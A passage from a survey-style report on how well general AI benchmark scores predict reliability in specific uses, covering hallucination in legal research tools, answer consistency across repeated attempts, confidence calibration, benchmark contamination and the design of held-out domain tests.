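
General ability predicts scores less well when a test rewards models for declining to answer. Among open models in AA-Omniscience, larger ones recalled more facts but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability but poorly on the Omniscience Index, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. Jackson and colleagues conclude that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate, but they give no correlation,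 and a few striking exceptions could occur even if the correlation were moderate. Leading models with similar general scores can still have very different hallucination rates. In 2026 figures listed by Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the general index and had a hallucination rate of 86%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 and had a rate of 36%.

Model rankings also varied between fields within AA-Omniscience. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index overall, at 4.8, and led in law, software and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In a field with 1,000 questions, the index has a margin of error of about five points for a model that answers 39% of questions correctly and 39% incorrectly. The top-scoring model in a field may therefore not be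 the best one for it, although Grok 4 Fast's rise of nine places in science is harder to explain by chance.

Correlations across a few models can also change a great deal when researchers add more. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which studied safety tests for agents rather than hallucination, one correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across 20. The result from 14 models should be treated with caution for the same reason.

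### Error rates in legal research tools

Law is a hard test of transfer because a model has to find the right rule, check that it is still in force, and report it correctly. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools. They published their questions before running the test, so they could not later choose the ones that made the tools look bad.

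The tools use retrieval-augmented generation. They search a legal database for relevant documents, and a language model writes an answer based on them. The companies had made strong claims for this method, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

Legal experts wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, including bar exam questions, and 70 covered rules that differed between places or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A separate grader, working only from the written grading rules, agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of 48 sampled answers.

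| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool. As with Models A and B, which tools look alike depends on the scoring rule.

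All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. That comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4 was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which encourages guessing.

Many of the errors would be hard for a tenant to spot, and some would be hard for a busy lawyer. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. It also reported several rulings as the opposite of what the court decided. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by another judge. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure. A real citation is of little use if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, is out of date or doesn't support the claim.

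### Newer legal tests

The products have changed since these results. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates Lexis' Protégé and the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and compared them with lawyers. All four products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's press release on Business Wire reports 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing, so the study can't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

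In the most recent comparable study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli built eight systems by pairing four language models with two search methods, BM25 (which searches for matching words) and E5 (which searches for similar meaning). The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. Das and colleagues split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if its evidence failed to support even one claim.

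| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4 on general tests. It hallucinated less than GPT-4 with BM25 but about twice as often with E5, and the E5 difference is too large to be due to chance. Part of that difference comes from GPT-5's longer answers, which made more claims, but a larger share of those claims was also unsupported.

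Das and colleagues also give stricter rates that count only claims the evidence contradicts. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 had the lowest strict rate with both search methods, which suggests that it often added material the evidence didn't cover but seldom contradicted the law. These figures need caution because in several cases the strict rate is higher than the ordinary one, which is impossible if both rules were applied to the same judgements about the same claims.

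Questions in the style of legal experts generally produced fewer hallucinations than those in the style of ordinary citizens, the people a legal-aid clinic serves. Questions with false assumptions caused many hallucinations in a further set of 142 questions that Das and colleagues used to check their results. Magesh and colleagues had instead found the highest accuracy on such questions, but they also counted a reply as correct if it said that no relevant sources existed. Both studies used few questions with false assumptions.

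A clinic could use a second model to check the citations for errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could work in several steps, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have to investigate many false alarms.

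### Whether a general score would have predicted the legal errors

A general score could not have explained the differences between the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so it would have had the same model score as GPT-4 on SimpleQA or MMLU, yet it hallucinated less than GPT-4 did alone and about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis published few technical details, so a buyer might not have known which model's score to look up.

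General scores predict hallucination better in the results from Das and colleagues, who identified every model. Averaged over the four settings, the small Llama model hallucinated in 39% of answers, Mixtral in 24%, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4 in 19%. A clinic choosing by general ability would have avoided Llama but picked GPT-5 over GPT-4. That choice would have been right with one search method and wrong with the other.

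Evidence on citations over time is less favourable. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, although it does better on general tests. The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That growth partly reflects wider use of AI for legal work, so it doesn't show that the models are getting worse.

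A model's score on AA-Omniscience's law questions should be a better guide to its reliability in legal research than a general average, because the questions cover legal facts and the scoring penalises guessing. But recalling which county contained a farm is a different task from noticing that a later court overruled a case. None of these studies compared the law score with errors in legal research across the same models, so a legal clinic can't yet know how much the score would help.

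## Whether a high average means dependable answers in each case

Even if a legal-aid clinic knew how often a tool got eviction deadlines wrong, it would not know which tenants would get a wrong date, or whether a tenant who asked again would get a different one. Reliability includes both how predictable a model's errors are and how consistent its answers are, and two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on both.

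### Two models that are right 95% of the time

Suppose one model errs at random, so every answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Another model always gets the same 5% of questions wrong and the rest right.

| | Random errors | Same errors every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Questions it gets right on all of eight attempts | 66% | 95% |
| Accuracy if the most common of three answers counts | 99% | 95% |

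If pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i, average accuracy is the average of pᵢ, and the share of questions that a model gets right on all k attempts is the average of pᵢᵏ. With an average accuracy of 95% and eight attempts, that share must lie between 66% (0.95⁸) and 95%.

Random and recurring errors also need different remedies. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most random errors, at least when the answer is a date or a label. This is harder in a conversation, where no two replies are the same. Repetition doesn't remove errors that recur every time, so the clinic would have to identify the questions that cause them and send those to a person.

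A model that repeats the same errors is easier to test, because one attempt at a question shows how it will answer next time. But its errors may always affect the same people, such as tenants who write in a second language.

### Measuring consistency

Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts are correct. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one is correct, which suits work such as programming, where someone can run each attempt and keep one that works. A tenant who asks a model for a deadline can't test the answers this way, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

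If a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With five correct answers out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong one. Pass^4 is therefore 0.33, although accuracy on that question is 83%.

Researchers measure stability under rewording by changing details that should not affect the answer and checking whether the answer stays the same, much as NOHARM did with its altered medical cases. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

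In simulations of people, a model can also be too stable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people's answers agreed across paraphrases of the same question about 85% of the time, while those of eight out of nine models always agreed. Reversing the order of the answer options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for a Mistral model and 0.3 for an OpenAI model. A pollster would want a model to change its answers about as much as people do, even though a clinic would want no change at all.

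### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 recent models could answer simple questions correctly every time. They wrote 136 questions and three variants of each, with changes such as new names or a different picture layout. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three people got right.

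Each model answered all 544 prompts six times, without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one version | Four attempts at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
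| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score, which requires all 16 answers to a prompt to be correct. The size of this drop depends on how the errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right on only about 70% of prompts (0.978¹⁶). It did so on 92.4%, which means that its errors are concentrated on a few prompts and that asking again would seldom correct them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

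A model that failed one version of a question usually got the other three right. But different models often failed the same version. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. A clinic that used a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer errors than if the two models' errors were unrelated.

Single-attempt accuracy ranked the models almost exactly as the strictest score did, with a rank correlation above 0.99 in the published figures. It was much less useful for judging how dependable each model was. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29 points behind on the strictest score.

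Scores from a different benchmark can be a worse guide. Claude Fable 5.1, which led Vals AI's MMLU-Pro leaderboard in September 2026, came fourteenth of the 18 models here, with a strictest score of 49.7%. It scored 81.5% on reasoning and language but 30.5% on vision, which MMLU-Pro doesn't test. A company's choice of settings also matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at a low one, so a company that chose the cheaper, low setting would get a much less consistent model.

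These scores are probably lower than everyday questions would produce, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would do so repeatedly. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and only three of the 136 questions concern implied meaning or sarcasm, so the exam is weak evidence about consistency in social tasks.

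### Errors on easy questions since 2020

Older models also failed on simple questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganising information, using 15 wordings of each request. They also asked people how hard the questions were.

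Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but they still made some at almost every level of difficulty, including the lowest. GPT-4 was an exception on easier science questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when told to "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Later models were less sensitive to wording, but their answers still varied somewhat with it at every level of difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions.

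Arithmetic and simple text procedures now cause models far fewer problems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% by the strictest measure on the part of Humanity's First Exam that covers them. Errors are now more common with pictures, and how hard people find a question seems to be a poorer guide to whether models will get it wrong. Models were right in 89% of single attempts at the original questions that all four people had solved, and in 93% of attempts at those that only three had solved.

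This may be partly because Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that were easy for models. But if the same is true of ordinary cases, a clinic can't make a tool safe by giving it only cases that look simple.

### Rating what each question demands

A detailed description of a question might predict errors better than a general impression of its difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2024 study, compares each question's demands with a model's abilities.

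1. Rate each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Written instructions describe each level and give examples. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
2. Check the ratings. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a common set of ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with these averaged 0.86, on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good.
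3. Give the questions to a model. For each scale, calculate the share it gets right at each level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. A failure is then more likely to come from the ability in question.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which it gets half of the questions right.

The curve has the same form as the one Kearns used, without the allowance for guessing. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), puts the ability of Llama 3.1 405B in natural science at 4.3, which means it has a one-in-two chance of correctly answering a question with a demand of 4.3. A clinic needs much better odds. If α, the steepness of the curve, were 2, a model with that ability would have a 95% chance of answering correctly only on questions with a demand of about 2.8 or less.

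The 18 abilities make up a model's ability profile. Unlike a general factor, the profile does not depend on which other models the researchers tested. It also helps explain why a model can do well on one reasoning test and badly on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question has a demand of 2, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 or 5.

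### How well the ratings predict single answers

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would get a question right. Each program used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

They scored the predictions with AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A model's average accuracy, used as the prediction, also scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same probability.

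| Questions to predict | Using the ratings | Using a Llama model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings were therefore most useful on unfamiliar material, where a buyer most needs help. But with an AUROC of 0.75, the program still ranks the wrong answer above the right one in a quarter of right-wrong pairs. A clinic could use such predictions to decide which answers a person should check first, but not to skip checking the rest.

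Predictions were also less accurate for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, at 0.71 on new benchmarks compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. This is a concern because today's leading models, like o1, reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues think a shortage of very hard questions partly explains the lower accuracy, in which case a harder set could improve the predictions.

### How far the scales cover social skills

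Only one of the 18 scales, "mind modelling and social cognition", concerns dealing with people. It covers reasoning about what others believe, want, intend and feel. The Sally-Anne test, a classic false-belief task, might rate 4 on this scale and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

Most benchmarks in the collection mainly contain questions that rate 0 on the social scale. The 2025 version of the paper counts only around 300 questions for this scale, about 2% of the total, and advises caution about the results. On those questions, models that reason step by step had clearly higher social ability than the others.

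A helpline could have its callers' messages rated on all 18 scales, but the predictions would rest on very few similar examples. A single scale may also be too coarse, since models' rankings on the separate emotional skills in *AttuneBench* were largely independent. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to add scales, and adding one for each such skill might help.

The method also needs questions that have correct answers, so it does not suit tasks such as negotiation.

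### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Another way to find doubtful answers is to have the model state its confidence in each one. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

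ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. If a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and 70 are right, the error is 0.2.

A model can be well calibrated without showing which answers need checking. If it is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, its calibration error is 0, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A clinic also needs the model to state lower confidence when it is wrong.

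A model's confidence figure can change considerably depending on how a researcher obtains it. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) used US census survey responses to test how well models estimated the probability of outcomes for individual people. Base models were too uncertain and models trained to follow instructions were too confident when researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice answers. Asking the instruction-trained models to state a number instead made them much better calibrated but slightly worse at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Those models are now outdated, but researchers who estimate people's risks with newer ones should still check the method of asking as well as the model.

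A model's confidence can also be informative on one set of questions and useless on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models several short tests of confidence. In one, the models answered 24 questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 88 out of 100, because its confidence tended to be higher when it was right. It scored lowest, with 41, on a different test of 12 factual questions. It stated 100% confidence in eleven answers and 95% in the other, but four were marked wrong. A clinic that had a person check only answers with less than 80% confidence would have missed all four errors.

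The gap between 88 and 41 is probably exaggerated. The score of 41 includes penalties for stating nearly the same confidence every time, and Oliveira set the thresholds for those penalties after seeing the results. Without the penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88. The marking also counted a correct list of Nobel Prize winners as wrong because Gemini had included a middle initial. With so few questions, one such mistake can noticeably change a score. None of the tests met Oliveira's standard of reliability.

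The study gives buyers little basis for judging a model's calibration from its general score. The models' average results on four of the confidence tests had a rank correlation of 0.64 with MMLU scores, but with only eight models, the true value could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.93.

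## How to test whether a score transfers: held-out and domain-specific evaluation

Suppose a charity that advises people on welfare benefits wants a language model to answer claimants' questions, and is considering one that leads several benchmarks. The charity could test the model on enquiries from its own clients to check whether it is reliable for this work, but the result will be informative only if the model hasn't seen the answers before and the test includes enough typical cases.

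### How contamination raises scores

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from much of the web, where people post test questions and discuss the answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that a search of one large public collection of web text found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's to be contaminated.

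Finding a question in the training text doesn't show how much it raised a model's score, since the model might have answered correctly anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect experimentally, using 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained pairs of copies of two models so that, for every task, one copy in each pair had learned the fact and the other had not.

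Learning the fact that a task depended on raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was nearly as large when Singh reworded the questions, so rewording a test may not remove the advantage. These figures can't be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, because each fact appeared 64 times in the training examples (32 times in each of two formats) and the tasks were impossible without it.

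Close copies can also help a model answer questions it has never seen. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems that were worded differently from benchmark questions but needed the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test. Developers usually filter training data by matching strings of text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

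The researchers then trained three small models on ordinary examples mixed with rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. They chose the proportion of rewritten questions to match what they had found in Olmo 3's data. The models' accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than that of models trained on the ordinary examples alone.

### Looking for leaked questions

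Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of test questions in its output. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K question containing the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the phrase exactly, it has very likely memorised the question.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter check on four public base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers, and reproduced a typing error. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the correct answer all matched. By this rule, ERNIE leaked 80.1% of GSM8K, 34.6% of GPQA's main set and 6.9% of MMLU, but only 0.4%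 of MMLU-Pro.

They then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE dropped from first to last. The adjusted averages are not estimates of real ability, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without seeing them first. Finding no leaks also does not prove that the training data were clean, since a model may not write out everything it has memorised.

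Rewording the questions is an easier check. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions so that they described key people or things indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell by 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in both law and moral scenarios. These figures call for caution because an indirect description can make a question harder even for a model that never saw the original. Averaging by subject also gives a drop of 11.5 points rather than 7.0, although the two averages should be nearly equal. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, which suggests a fault in the testing.

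### What freshly written tests found

A more convincing check is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model.

The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers checked this. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

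Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so its original score had exaggerated a real ability. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports substantially inflated scores for some models in a similar test of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

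Newer results are also mixed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests two coding agents on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of the drop could be because the changed tasks are harder. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that contamination had raised leading models' scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Inflation therefore seems to vary by model and test, so a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

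Another approach is to keep adding questions written after the models were trained. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does this with newly published medical reviews. Its September 2026 results cover seven recent models and 185 reviews published since July 2025. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an F1 score of only 0.41. A model trained on text from after July 2025 may still have seen some of the older reviews, so each model has to be tested on reviews published after its training data ends.

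### The public and private cases in NOHARM

A held-out set is a group of test items kept from the model and its developers until the test. Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases in NOHARM, the benchmark of harm in medical advice, in June 2026 and kept the other 70% private as a held-out set. Across the models they tested, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95.

That correlation doesn't rule out contamination, because it would be just as high if every model had gained ten points on the public cases. The gap between a model's public and private scores is more informative. To see what contamination would look like, Wu and colleagues gave two models the public answers. They put the public cases and the experts' recommendations into Gemini 3.5 Flash's prompt, and trained the small MedGemma 1.5 4B on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the public set but not on the private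 one. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern.

The training set had 330 examples, which corresponds to 30 cases in 11 versions each. Keeping all versions of a case on the same side of the split matters, because otherwise a model that had memorised one version could recognise another in the private set.

NOHARM's private set therefore protects well against memorised answers, but less well against the problem Spiesberger and colleagues found, in which training on near-copies raised scores on unseen questions from the same test. Public and private cases come from the same hospital and have the same format, so a developer who trained on many similar cases might improve on both without improving elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second test from the same field, which for NOHARM could be a set of cases from another hospital.

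A held-out set also can't show that its items represent the real task. Physicians chose NOHARM's cases partly for containing enough detail, and in 61% of them specialists then made small changes to the recommendations or added missing facts. The private cases went through the same selection and editing, so a model could do equally well on both sets and still fail with patients who leave out important symptoms. The charity would make the same mistake if it had its advisers write all 200 of its secret enquiries, because many claimants don't know, as advisers do, which facts decide a claim.

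### From a decision to a test

The charity could test a model as follows.

1. Define the decision. Choosing between two models needs a different test from deciding whether a model may reply without an adviser checking. Set the pass mark before seeing any results, and compare the model with what claimants would get otherwise, which may be a three-week wait.
2. Sample real cases. Draw recent enquiries at random and remove names, but leave in the spelling mistakes and missing facts. Draw extra cases of rare but risky kinds, such as appeals, and reduce their weight when calculating the overall result.
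3. Have experts label the cases. At least two advisers should judge each one independently, and the charity should measure how well they agree before it compares any models.
4. Weight errors by the harm they could do.
5. Check the results for groups who might get worse advice, such as people who write in a second language.
6. Monitor the model in use. Check a random sample of replies every month, and repeat the test when the benefit rules or the model change. Stoltz and colleagues note that OpenAI's models may change even within the same version.

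These steps test only the model's answers, so the charity would also need a trial with users, like the Oxford one, to learn what claimants do with those answers.

The third step needs care because simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two advisers judge 100 replies, each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 90 of them. They would have agreed on 82% by chance, because nearly all the replies are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

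κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Of the 15 replies that at least one adviser considered unsafe, the advisers agreed on only five. If experts can't agree on which replies are unsafe, the charity has to clarify its definition before testing anything.

For the fourth step, NOHARM gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. A model that makes ten mild errors and one severe error therefore has a worse weighted total than a model that makes 25 mild errors, 34 against 25, even though it makes fewer errors. The two would tie if a severe error had a weight of 15. Wu and colleagues chose weights that could be changed slightly with little effect on the ranking of models. The charity should make the same check, but a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights are right. To judge that, the charity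 would have to consider what claimants lose, such as a week's money or their home.

### Résumés with a known better candidate

In some fields, experts' judgements are a poor standard. Recruiters can be biased, and a company seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by constructing pairs of résumés for which the right choice was clear.

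The researchers collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a weaker version with one to three of them removed, and a stronger version with one to three preferred qualifications added. A good screening model should always pick the candidate with more of the relevant qualifications. The researchers also made pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording and different signs of race or gender. The screening model should decline to choose between these.

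All nine models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for five of them on software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better candidate, generated résumés | Picked the better candidate, real résumés | Declined to choose between equals, generated résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
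| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% |

GPT-5 picked the better candidate 98% to 99% of the time when the pair differed by three qualifications, but only 83% to 90% of the time when they differed by one. Many applicants for a competitive job probably differ by only about one qualification.

The two Llama models show why one number is not enough. The larger model picked the better candidate slightly less often than the smaller one, mostly because it declined to choose. The smaller model nearly always chose, even when the candidates were equal. An employer with staff to review the pairs a model leaves undecided might prefer the larger one.

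Scores fell by 9 points on average when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real résumés from Reddit instead of generated ones. They describe the ranking of models as stable, but Gemma dropped from second to sixth of nine. A test built from generated documents may therefore be too easy and may favour the wrong model. The researchers say passing it is necessary but not sufficient, because real candidates seldom differ only by a few extra qualifications.

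The charity could build similar pairs from real enquiries. The model's answer should change when an edit raises a claimant's savings above the limit for a benefit, but not when it changes only the claimant's name.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the charity tests two models on 200 cases each, and they get 92% and 90% right. If each model had its own set of cases, the margin of error for the difference would be

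1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of cases per model. This comes to 5.6 points, so the first model could be anywhere from 7.6 points better to 3.6 points worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the charity would need about 3,200 cases per model.

Giving both models the same cases helps, because cases that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of cases that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. The margin of error is then

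1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If b is 6 and c is 2, the margin halves to 2.8 points, but the charity still couldn't tell the models apart. Even if b were 4 and c were 0, two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. But if the models disagree on about 4% of cases, roughly 800 shared cases would give the same 80% chance. Pairing helps most when models tend to fail on the same cases, as they often did on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions.

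The cases also have to be reasonably independent. NOHARM has 1,100 prompts, but they are versions of 100 cases, and a model that does badly on one version tends to do badly on the others. The effective number of cases is

total / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. Wu and colleagues report values of ρ from 0.5 to 0.85, which makes the 1,100 prompts worth only about 116 to 183 independent cases. Ten messages from the same claimant would likewise be worth far fewer than ten from different people.

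Rare, serious errors need a separate sample-size calculation. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so a 300-case test with no serious errors can't rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, if the charity answers 20,000 enquiries a year, 200 people could get seriously harmful advice. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

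The same calculation applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the cases come from people writing in a second language, a perfect result on those 20 still allows an error rate as high as 14% for that group.

### Predicting success without labels

Leave-one-family-out prediction needs labelled results from other models, and a new service may have none. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, looked for warning signs that need no labels. They had GPT-4o and three smaller models estimate probabilities for 316 tasks from 31 datasets, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes. They then used the real outcomes to check which signs predicted success.

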